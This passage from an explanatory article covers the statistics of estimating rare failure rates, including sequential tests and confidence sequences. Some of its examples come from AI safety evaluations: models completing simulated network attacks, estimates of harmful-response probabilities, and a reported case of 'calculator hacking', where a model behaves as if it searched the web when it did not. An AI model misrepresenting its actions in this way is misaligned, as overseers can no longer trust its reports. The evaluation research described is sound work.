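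Wilson's interval has become a common replacement. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), for instance, uses it because its groups of tasks are small and many of the observed rates are close to zero. Budde and colleagues class Wilson's interval as unsound because they require the stated coverage at every true success rate. Bowyer and colleagues instead average coverage over a range of true rates. Wilson's interval does well by that standard, and they consider Clopper–Pearson too wide.

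The difference matters most for very reliable systems. If a robot's crash probability is 0.00058, about 1 in 1,700, then about 84% of samples of 300 trajectories contain no crash, and their 95% Wilson interval includes the true value. A single crash raises the lower limit to 0.00059, just above the true value, so any sample with a crash misses it and the coverage is only about 84%. These errors are at least cautious, because they make the robot look more dangerous than it is, unlike most of the textbook interval's errors at a safety of 0.99.

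A laboratory that publishes hundreds of success rates can reasonably care about average coverage. But a safety claim about one robot concerns a single true probability, and the person making the claim cannot know whether coverage is poor at that value. Clopper–Pearson is the sound choice, and with large samples it needs only slightly more trajectories than Wilson, about 1% more for one point of error at p = 0.5.

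### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Ten runs give wide intervals whichever method the tester uses. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete the attack, which has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

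On these numbers alone, the first checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 attempts could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the exact 95% interval). For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. The first checkpoint and GPT-5.5 scored the same, but this is weak evidence that they are equally capable.

The ten attempts also don't show by themselves that the newer checkpoint is better. If both checkpoints had the same chance of success, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six, in either direction, about 37% of the time. This figure comes from Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions without a normal approximation. However, AISI had other evidence of improvement, since the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

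AISI's graphs show the average number of steps completed, with shading from the worst run to the best. The shading can only widen as runs are added, whereas a confidence interval generally narrows. AISI gives no confidence interval for the completion rates, although it warns readers of the May results not to treat any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

The number of attempts needed depends on the claim. One completed attempt is enough to show that the model can carry out the whole simulated attack, and that claim needs no interval. Estimating the completion rate to within 10 percentage points would take a little over 100 attempts if the rate is near one half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts for each checkpoint. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language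 model reads and writes), so 50 attempts could use 5 billion.

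## Rare failures and samples without any failure

Suppose a robot crashes in one run out of 1,000 on average. The probability that 500 trajectories contain no crash is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If there is no crash, the estimated safety stays at 100% from the first trajectory to the last, and the convergence plot is a flat line. The textbook standard error is zero, every batch has the same success rate, and resampling the 500 successes produces only successes.

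Such a record still limits how often the robot can plausibly crash.

### The upper bound after n runs without a failure

If the crash probability is p, then n independent trajectories all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. For 95% confidence, the engineer rules out every p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

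upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about exp(−3/n), or 1 − 3/n when n is large. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| Trajectories, none with a crash | Upper bound on crash probability | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |
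| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

An engineer who sees no crashes in n sampled trajectories can claim 99% safety at 95% confidence if 0.99^n is at most 0.05. The smallest such n is 299, so a sample of 300 is just large enough. Plans that tolerate a few crashes need more trajectories. With no crashes, a claim of 99.9% safety takes 2,995 trajectories and a claim of 99.99% takes 29,956.

A robot that is only slightly better than the requirement will usually fail such a test. With a true safety of 99.5%, it gets through 299 trajectories without a crash only 22% of the time, and with 99.9%, only 74% of the time.

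The Clopper–Pearson formula that Budde and colleagues recommend gives a somewhat higher limit for a sample without failures, about 3.7/n, because it splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. An engineer who decides beforehand to report only an upper limit can use the whole 5% for it.

The rule also shows how little a test without failures can rule out for a widely used product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to predict how often a new language model will misbehave. The method takes real conversations with an earlier model, keeps everything up to one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next response. The paper notes that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it appears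 is about 10%. If it doesn't, the rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

### Relative error

If the true crash probability is 0.001 and the estimate is zero, the error is only 0.1 percentage points. By the standard of the previous section this is an excellent estimate, yet it misses the whole of the risk. For rare failures, the useful measure is the relative error, which is the error divided by the true probability. Dividing the standard error by p gives

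relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the expected number of failures in the sample, so relative precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the engineer records. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. That requires 900 trajectories at a crash probability of 0.1, 9,900 at 0.01, and 99,900 at 0.001, so the required sample size grows roughly as 1/p.

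Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) state in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as p shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability approaches 1 if and only if np grows without bound. Adaptive procedures such as EBStop, which Budde and colleagues list for relative errors, can find a suitable sample size during the test, but they do not make failures more frequent.

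### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars are a well-known example of this arithmetic. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) compares them with American drivers, whose death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this takes about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

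That is the requirement for an upper bound. Estimating the cars' own death rate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. If the cars' rate equaled the human rate, this would take about 8.8 billion miles.

An analyst can get results much sooner by counting more common events, such as crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. If an event is 100 times as common as a death, the same relative precision takes a hundredth of the miles. But to draw a conclusion about deaths, the analyst must also assume that these crashes are as likely to kill someone when the car drives itself as when a human drives. A car might avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that causes deadly ones. Developers also change the software while the miles accumulate, so the early miles describe a policy that no longer drives the car.

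### Adding what was known before the test

If a robot completes 299 sampled trajectories without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability p is the same whether the robot was carefully engineered or hastily assembled. Bayesian statistics can take this difference into account. The engineer first describes what they believe about p as a probability distribution, called the prior. They then multiply the prior at each p by the probability of observing no failures in n trajectories, (1 − p)^n, and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. This gives the posterior, from which they can calculate the probability that p is below 1%.

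The prior matters most when there are no failures. If all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that p exceeds b is (1 − b)^(n+1). The engineer then needs 298 trajectories without a failure to be 95% sure that p is below 1%, one fewer than before. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and requires only about 190. Statisticians use both priors as neutral starting points, but switching from the first to the second cuts the required sample size by more than a third without any new information about the robot.

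Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. Reliability researchers including Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao, who also co-wrote the robot study, developed it for safety-critical software. The assessor states one prior belief, for example that the system meets an engineering goal ε with probability θ, and then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic result.

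In the simplest case, this prior is easy to find. Suppose that the requirement is p ≤ b, where b is larger than ε, and that the test had n clean trajectories. Among the values of p that meet the goal, ε itself is the least likely to produce a clean record, so the pessimist puts all of θ there. Among the values that violate the requirement, those just above b are the most likely to produce one, so the remaining 1 − θ goes there. The posterior probability that the system meets the requirement is then at least

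θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

If the failure probability must be at most 1% and the goal is 0.1%, an assessor who gives the goal a prior probability of 0.9 needs 83 trajectories without a failure to be 95% confident that the requirement is met. With a prior probability of 0.5 the number is 326, more than the 299 of the ordinary bound, and with 0.1 it is 569. The same calculation for cars, with a goal of one tenth of the human death rate, gives about 76 million miles for a prior probability of 0.9 and 300 million for 0.5.

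Prior knowledge can therefore replace most of the testing, but only if it is already strong, and θ needs separate evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the approach to runs that may depend on each other. They add a second unknown, the probability that a run fails given that the previous one failed.

Formal verification is one possible source of such evidence. For the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compute a region that contains every state the robot can reach from a range of starting states. If the region touches no obstacle, no trajectory from that range ends in a crash, including those that sampling would almost never draw. Suppose that such proofs cover 90% of the starts that occur in operation. Then 299 crash-free trajectories from the other 10% limit the crash probability for those starts to 1%, and the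 overall crash probability to 0.1%. Sampling alone would need 2,995 crash-free trajectories to reach the same limit. The proofs hold only for the sensor errors and the model of the robot's motion that the engineer assumed.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends nearly all its trajectories on uneventful runs. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent on purpose and corrects for this afterwards:

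1. The engineer changes the probabilities in the simulator so that dangerous trajectories occur more often.
2. They record n trajectories from the changed simulator.
3. They give each trajectory that fails a weight, which is its probability in the original simulator divided by its probability in the changed one.
4. They add up the weights and divide by n.

A trajectory that the changed simulator produces ten times as often counts for a tenth as much, so the estimate is correct on average.

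In an invented example, a sensor fault occurs in 1 of 1,000 trajectories. The robot crashes in half of the trajectories with the fault and in no others, so the crash probability is 0.0005. An engineer raises the probability of the fault to 0.5 and records 1,000 trajectories. About 500 contain the fault and about 250 crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0005, with a relative standard error of about 5.5%. Plain sampling would need about 666,000 trajectories for the same precision, and 1,000 plain samples would probably contain no crash.

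*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to harmful responses. The paper first shows why testing a single response to each request gives little information about a model. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the most probable response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When 10,000 responses were sampled at random for each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

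The changed simulator is an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so anyone with access to the model's internals can easily compute the weights. The results generally agreed with those of plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 took 500 responses.

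The agreement is tested only where plain sampling can provide a comparison. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained nothing harmful, so their estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was not checked this way. Their estimates also vary enormously with wording. One of 25 rephrasings of that request, none designed to defeat the model's safeguards, had an estimated probability of 0.0015.

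Another approach fits a distribution to a model's internal activations and extrapolates from it to estimate the probability of the rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with importance sampling on small models. Importance sampling was more accurate, though both were better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one activation-based method errs mainly by overestimating the probability of rare events.

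### When importance sampling settles too early

Importance sampling can also produce a flat convergence plot at the wrong value. Suppose the robot in the example also crashes whenever it meets a glass wall, which its laser scanner cannot detect. This happens in 1 of 500 trajectories, never in one with a sensor fault, so the true crash probability is now 0.0005 + 0.002 = 0.0025. The engineer does not know about this weakness, and the changed simulator happens to include a glass wall in only 1 of 100,000 trajectories.

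A sample of 1,000 trajectories from the changed simulator has a 99% chance of containing no glass wall. The engineer then sees about 250 crashes and estimates a crash probability of about 0.0005, with a relative standard error of 5.5%. After 10,000 trajectories, the reported relative standard error has fallen to 1.7%, but there is still a 90% chance that no glass wall has appeared. On average, the first one appears at about trajectory 100,000. Its weight is 0.002/0.00001 = 200, so this one trajectory adds 200/100,000 = 0.002 to the estimated crash probability, making it five times as large.

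The sample had many crashes, but hardly any of the kind that matters most in operation. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) measure this mismatch with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. It is the average of log(p/q) over real failures, where p is a failure's probability among real failures and q is its probability in the changed simulator. If log(p/q) varies little between failures, the required sample size is roughly exp(D).

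In the example without glass, every crash has a ratio of 1/0.25 = 4, so even a small sample gives a rough estimate. With the glass wall, 20% of real crashes have a ratio of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 and the other 80% have a ratio of 0.8/0.00001 = 80,000. Here exp(D) is about 8,000, which is far too few trajectories, because the logarithm of the ratio varies so much. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that covers such cases. In effect, it requires n to be much larger than the ratio for practically every real failure, which here means well over 80,000 trajectories.

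An engineer who does not know about the glass wall cannot calculate these ratios. The usual substitute is to estimate the variance from the sample and stop sampling when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is unsound in principle. For any tolerance, they give a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance. The sample size needed for a correct estimate, however, can be arbitrarily large. Because their sample size is extremely large, the theorem does not show how often the check fails in practice. In an example with a known answer, they estimate a quantity for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time by tossing a fair coin instead. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples and misrepresented the actual error.

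A small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for convergence, because the variance estimate depends on the same weights as the estimate it is used to check. If the sample is missing the large weights, both estimates are too low.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest using the largest single weight as a share of the total instead, averaged over repeated samples. If this share is above about 1%, the sample is too small. They expect the test to work for many natural problems, but it fails in a case they construct, where one rare outcome has half the total probability and all the others have equal, small weights. The glass wall is a similar case. If the engineer calculates weights for all 1,000 trajectories, including those without a crash, the largest is about 0.2% of the total, so the sample passes the test.

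### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities alone and approaches the failure in stages. For the robot, the stages could be coming within 50 centimetres of an obstacle, coming within 20, and crashing. The engineer records 1,000 trajectories and finds that 100 come within 50 centimetres. They restart the simulator from the moments when those 100 got that close, with new random numbers, until they have 1,000 continuations. If 100 of these come within 20 centimetres, the engineer restarts from those moments in the same way, and perhaps 100 of the last 1,000 crash. The estimate is the product of the three shares:

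0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The event in each stage has a probability of at least 1 in 10. If the continuations were independent, 3,000 trajectories would give a relative standard error of about 16%, which plain sampling needs about 37,000 trajectories to reach. In practice, continuations that share a starting point resemble each other, which reduces the gain.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a version for language models that needs only the models' responses. A list of random numbers determines each prompt, and a score measures how severe the response is, such as its length when the concern is a model that keeps generating text at great cost. They keep the prompts with the most severe responses, make small random changes to those prompts' numbers, and accept a changed prompt only if its response's score meets the current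 threshold. They then raise the threshold and repeat. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report estimates from as few as 200 responses.

Eshra and colleagues used artificial sequences of tokens as prompts, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially depending on how they generated these sequences. They therefore present the results as a standardised comparison between models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

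Splitting also needs a score that rises before the failure happens. If the engineer bases the score on the distance to obstacles measured by the robot's own laser scanner, the score doesn't rise before a crash into a glass wall. The trajectory never reaches the first stage, so the estimate leaves out the crash.

### Forecasting behaviour that the test never produced

All the methods so far need failures in the sample, or at least close calls. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at a scale much larger than the test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model gives a harmful response to that query, instead of only checking whether its response is harmful. A thousand harmless responses can then still be informative, because some of the queries were more likely than others to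 produce a harmful one.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. For each of these, they compute the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then plot these logarithms against the scores, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻³. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the size of the exponent by the same factor, here 3/4. The exponent shrinks from 4 at 100 queries to 3 at 1,000, 2.25 at 10,000 and 1.69 at 100,000, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10^−1.69, or about 2%.

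Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In most of these tests, the harmful response was one fixed sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

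The extrapolation is valid only if the straight line continues beyond the data. In extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. The line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel shape, which Jones and colleagues assume. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Suppose that 1 query in 10,000 is in a rare language in which the model's safeguards do not work. A test of 1,000 queries contains no such query 90% of the time, and the ten highest scores then give no evidence of the problem.

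Angell and colleagues later tested parts of this reasoning with their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful response, instead of the probability of the fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random and the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts for a thousand times as many queries.

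Williams and colleagues forecast failure rates by counting, rather than by extrapolating a tail, and compared their forecasts with the rates after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A larger simulation would not have removed those differences.

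## Stopping when the result looks good enough

Most testers watch the success rate as the trajectories arrive and are tempted to stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough or lies above the requirement. The guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval does not hold if they stop this way, because it depends on the outcomes not affecting the number of trajectories.

Stopping for a reason unrelated to the results, such as an exhausted computing budget, does no harm. Dong and colleagues chose 300 after looking at a plot, but that doesn't matter much here because they kept to that number in later samples regardless of the results. An ordinary interval would be valid for those later samples.

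### Why repeated looks break the guarantee

Suppose a robot must succeed in 90% of its missions and its true success probability is exactly 0.9. An engineer records trajectories in batches of 100 and, after each batch, calculates a 95% interval from all the trajectories so far. Each interval has about a 5% chance of missing 0.9, but the chance that at least one misses is higher because each batch adds another interval that could miss.

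Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this chance in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). For normally distributed data and equally spaced looks at a 95% interval, it is:

| Number of looks | Chance that at least one interval misses the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

If the engineer looks at the results up to five times and stops at the first interval that excludes 0.9, they reach a wrong conclusion about 14% of the time. In about half of those cases, they report that the robot exceeds a requirement that it only just meets. The chance of a wrong conclusion rises by less than 5 percentage points per look because successive looks share most of their trajectories.

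With no limit on the number of looks, the chance that at least one has an error larger than 1.96 standard errors is 100%. Suppose the looks come after 100 trajectories, 10,000, a million and so on. At each new look, the earlier trajectories make up only 1% of the sample, so the new estimate is almost independent of the last one. Each look has about a 5% chance of an error that large, so an endless series of looks will eventually include one.

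The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the largest of these errors, measured in standard errors, grow like √(2 ln ln n), which is about 2.3 at a million trajectories and 2.5 at a billion. This slowly growing bound eventually passes any fixed multiple, so switching to a 99% interval only delays the problem. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer et al., 2026) uses this law to prove that the common intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, all fail in this way. At high confidence levels and a true probability of one half, the chance that such an interval contains the true probability at every sample size is zero.

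Even a very early stop can look reasonable. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, describe an analyst who plans to simulate 1,000 data sets to find out how often chance alone produces a result as extreme as the real one. None of the first 30 simulations produces one, so the analyst may feel sure that the final share will be below 5% and want to skip the other 970. But if the true share were exactly 5%, there would still be a 21% chance of seeing no such result in the first 30.

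### Stopping when the interval is narrow

A stopping rule can cause errors even if it ignores whether the robot passes. Under the Chow–Robbins rule, the tester recalculates the textbook interval after every trajectory and stops when the margin on either side of the estimate is at most ε. The program that Pangallo and colleagues used for agent-based models uses the same principle.

Chow and Robbins proved that the coverage of this procedure approaches the stated level as ε approaches zero. For any particular ε, coverage can be lower because the interval's width depends on the observed success rate. At a given sample size, the textbook interval is narrower when that rate is closer to 1, so the rule tends to stop early when the observed rate is higher than the robot's true success rate.

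Suppose the true success probability is 0.95, the tester wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the rule requires at least 30 trajectories before stopping. There is a 21% chance that the first 30 all succeed. The textbook interval is then the single point 1, so the tester stops with an interval that excludes the true value. Coverage is therefore at most 79%, well below the intended 95%.

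A small margin ε helps because it makes the sample size nearly fixed, so luck has much less influence on when the tester stops. At a success probability of 0.9, a margin of 5 points takes about 138 trajectories, and the stopping point typically varies by about 23%. A margin of 1 point takes about 3,460 trajectories, and the stopping point varies by only 4 or 5%.

Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of the rule for a margin of 5 points and a stated level of 90%. For some true probabilities, coverage was below 90%, even when they replaced the textbook interval with Clopper–Pearson, which is sound for a fixed sample size. Suppose the true crash probability is 10.2%. With the same settings, the tester stops after 29 trajectories if none has crashed, and after 45 if one has. In both cases the interval lies entirely below 10.2%. Together, these cases occur 7% of the time, whereas with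 a fixed sample size the interval would be too low at most 5% of the time.

One fix, due to Frey, uses a stricter confidence level at every look, chosen so that the whole procedure has the stated coverage. Budde and colleagues report that this level is very hard to find even for samples of 100 to 1,000.

### Wald's test

Sometimes the tester needs a decision more than an estimate. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test permits a look after every trajectory. Suppose that the requirement is a success probability of 98%. The engineer wants to tell a robot that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 97% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each case. They keep a running ratio:

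ratio = probability of the recorded outcomes if the true value is 0.99 / their probability if it is 0.97

The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.0206, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.03, or 1/3. The engineer accepts 99% when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, accepts 97% when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise records another trajectory.

If every trajectory succeeds, the number needed to accept 99% is

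ln 19 / ln(0.99/0.97) = 2.944/0.0204 ≈ 144.3

so the engineer stops after 145 successes in a row. A failure divides the ratio by 3, and making up for that takes ln 3/0.0204, or about 54 further successes. A robot with one failure therefore passes after about 200 trajectories. One that fails three times in its first 20 trajectories is out.

The test remains valid even though the outcomes determine when it stops. Every record that leads the engineer to accept 99% is at least 19 times as probable for a 99% robot as for a 97% robot. The total probability of these records is at most 1 for a 99% robot, so it is at most 1/19 for a 97% robot. The chance of wrongly accepting 99% when the true rate is 97% is therefore at most 5.3%. Wald's thresholds are slightly approximate, and an engineer who needs a strict 5% limit can raise the upper one to 20.

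On average, the test takes roughly 300 trajectories for a robot that succeeds 99% of the time and 230 for one that succeeds 97% of the time. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 520 for the same error rates. A run of 99 straight successes can rule out 97% sooner, since a 97% robot would have less than a 5% chance of achieving it. However, if the plan required 99 straight successes, a 99% robot would pass only 37% of the time.

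An engineer needs 299 successes to claim 99% safety at 95% confidence, so the 145 successes also support a weaker claim. They are evidence against a true safety rate of 97%, but they do not rule out 98.5%.

### The indifference region

Wald's test does not guarantee which answer the engineer will get if the true success probability is in the indifference region, between 97% and 99%. For a robot with a true probability of 98%, the test returns "99%" roughly 40% of the time, after about 400 trajectories on average. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound if the user treats the region as the tolerated error. Halving the region's width takes roughly four times as many trajectories.

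Some difficulty is unavoidable when the true probability is very close to the required one. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) classifies tests by what goes wrong in this case. Wald's test gives wrong answers too often. A test with a fixed sample size and a sound interval often ends without a conclusion. Other tests always reach a conclusion and keep to the stated error rate, but can need an enormous number of trajectories. If the true probability equals the requirement exactly, no sample can prove it, because a slightly different value would fit the data just as well.

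The engineer should therefore choose the region based on which mistakes matter. If it would be a serious mistake to accept a robot whose true probability of meeting the requirement is 97.5%, a region from 97% to 99% is too wide, no matter how small the stated error rate is.

### Two stages and planned looks

A tester can also choose the sample size in two stages to estimate a probability with a guarantee, as in the earlier example with a pilot of 200 trajectories. This is valid because the outcomes of the second stage cannot affect its length.

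In *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017) combine a rough interval with an inequality by Massart, which requires fewer trajectories than Okamoto's formula when the probability is far from one half. They apply the inequality to the value in the interval that requires the most trajectories. In the earlier example, that value was 0.83, with a margin of 2 points and an error chance of 4% left for the second stage. Massart's inequality then requires about 2,900 new trajectories, against Okamoto's 4,900. The Clopper–Pearson interval needs only about 1,520, so it is the better choice here.

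Testers who want to look at the result more than once can divide the allowed error among the looks, as they would among several properties. With five planned looks, they calculate a 99% interval at each, which is about 31% wider than a 95% interval.

If the number of looks isn't known in advance, each look can get a smaller share of the allowed error than the one before. One schedule allows an error of 0.05 × 6/(π²i²) at look number i. This is 3.0% at the first look, 0.76% at the second and 0.34% at the third, and the total over infinitely many looks is exactly 5%. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the looks are equally spaced and the allowed error halves each time, the width of the intervals does not approach zero, because the increasing strictness cancels the benefit of the extra data.

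Adding up the errors is also wasteful because it allows for every look going wrong on a separate occasion, but looks that share most of their trajectories tend to go wrong together.

### Confidence sequences and betting

A confidence sequence uses this overlap. It gives an interval after every trajectory, and there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The tester can therefore look as often as they like and stop for any reason.

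Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, describe a way to construct one from imaginary bets, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed. To test whether the true success probability is m, a bettor starts with one dollar and bets on each trajectory at odds that would be fair if m were correct. Let X be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After each trajectory,

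new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(X − m))

The bettor chooses λ before seeing the outcome and may base the choice on all earlier outcomes. λ is positive for a bet on success and negative for a bet on failure. The limits on λ keep the wealth from falling below zero.

If m is correct, the game is fair, and the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, they could stop on reaching 20 and have more than their starting dollar on average, which no strategy achieves in a fair game. This is Ville's inequality. If the wealth does reach 20, the tester rules out m. The tester does this for every m from 0 to 1, and the sets of values not yet ruled out after each sample form the confidence sequence.

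For example, let m be 0.97 and let the bettor stake two thirds of their money on success each time. Fair odds pay 3 dollars for every 97 staked, so a success multiplies the wealth by 1 + (2/3) × (3/97) ≈ 1.0206, and a failure leaves a third of it. These are the factors in Wald's test, so the ratio in that test is the wealth of someone betting against the claim that the success probability is 97%. It reaches 20 after 147 successes in a row.

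The stake affects how quickly the tester reaches a conclusion, but not the error rate. Staking everything would rule out even a success probability of 99% after 299 successes, the same number as in the fixed-size calculation for a sample without failures. But a single failure would then leave the tester with nothing, and later successes could not recover the money. If the true success probability is 99%, the money grows fastest in the long run with a stake of two thirds, which gamblers call the Kelly bet.

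Taga and colleagues study a tester who may stop early but can make only a limited number of observations. They show that it can then help to bet more than the Kelly criterion recommends when the wealth is behind schedule, and less when it is ahead. A neural network they trained to choose the bets matched or improved on the best earlier methods when observations were limited. The 5% error limit holds no matter how badly the network bets.

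A simple strategy that doesn't require a guess at the true value is to predict the next outcome from the record so far. After k successes in n trajectories, the bettor takes the chance of another success to be (k + 1)/(n + 2) and bets accordingly. The wealth against m is then

1 / [(n + 1) × probability of exactly k successes in n if the true value is m]

The interval contains every m for which this is below 20. For 270 successes in 300 trajectories, it runs from about 0.829 to 0.950, while the Clopper–Pearson interval for a fixed sample runs from 0.860 to 0.932. The freedom to stop at any time makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide, and matching the fixed-sample width takes about 900 trajectories. The extra trajectories are worthwhile when many tests can stop early, but a tester who will record all 300 regardless should calculate the fixed-sample interval once, at the end.

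### The flaw in methods for Markov decision processes

Kueffner and colleagues found the same mistake in published verification methods. These methods deal with Markov decision processes, which are like Markov chains except that in each state somebody has to choose an action, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. The target quantity is usually the highest probability of reaching a goal that any way of choosing actions can achieve. When the transition probabilities are unknown, most methods repeat three steps:

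1. They sample transitions from the system.
2. They calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability.
3. They use these intervals to calculate an upper and a lower bound on the target quantity.

If the bounds are too far apart, the method goes back to the first step. Each round uses the entire allowed error again. Kueffner and colleagues list six publications whose correctness proofs fail for this reason. They found only one earlier method, from 2019, that divides the error between rounds, but a bug in its code kept the program from doing so properly.

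It is less clear how often this produced wrong results. Kueffner and colleagues say they could not find a case where the existing programs based on Hoeffding's bound reliably fail. That bound is so conservative that it may hide the error. They did show that the proofs do not support the stated guarantees, and that a program with narrower intervals would have less protection against the error.

Their remedy is to divide the allowed error among all state-action pairs and run a confidence sequence for each pair. The bounds remain valid after every new observation, so the program can update them continuously and direct further sampling to the actions that currently look best. Their most efficient version uses a single bet to cover all possible next states together, which avoids dividing the error among those states.

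They report that their implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art, for which they used their own corrected version of the 2019 method. They ran 20 methods on standard benchmark models with between 62 and about 345,000 states, ten times each, and compared each method with the most efficient one for each model. On average (a geometric mean), the 2019 method needed 50 times as many samples as the most efficient method, and their best new method needed 1.3 times as many. The 2019 method therefore needed about 38 times as many samples as their best new method. When a method ran out of time on a model, they counted it as twice as bad as the worst method that finished.

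Confidence sequences account for only part of this saving, because the 2019 method samples in very large batches and uses Hoeffding's bound. A version of the three-step approach with smaller batches, Clopper–Pearson intervals and a better division of the error needed 5.9 times as many samples as the most efficient method. The best new method, which also has a valid proof, reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 4.5 compared with that version.

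### The Bayesian objection

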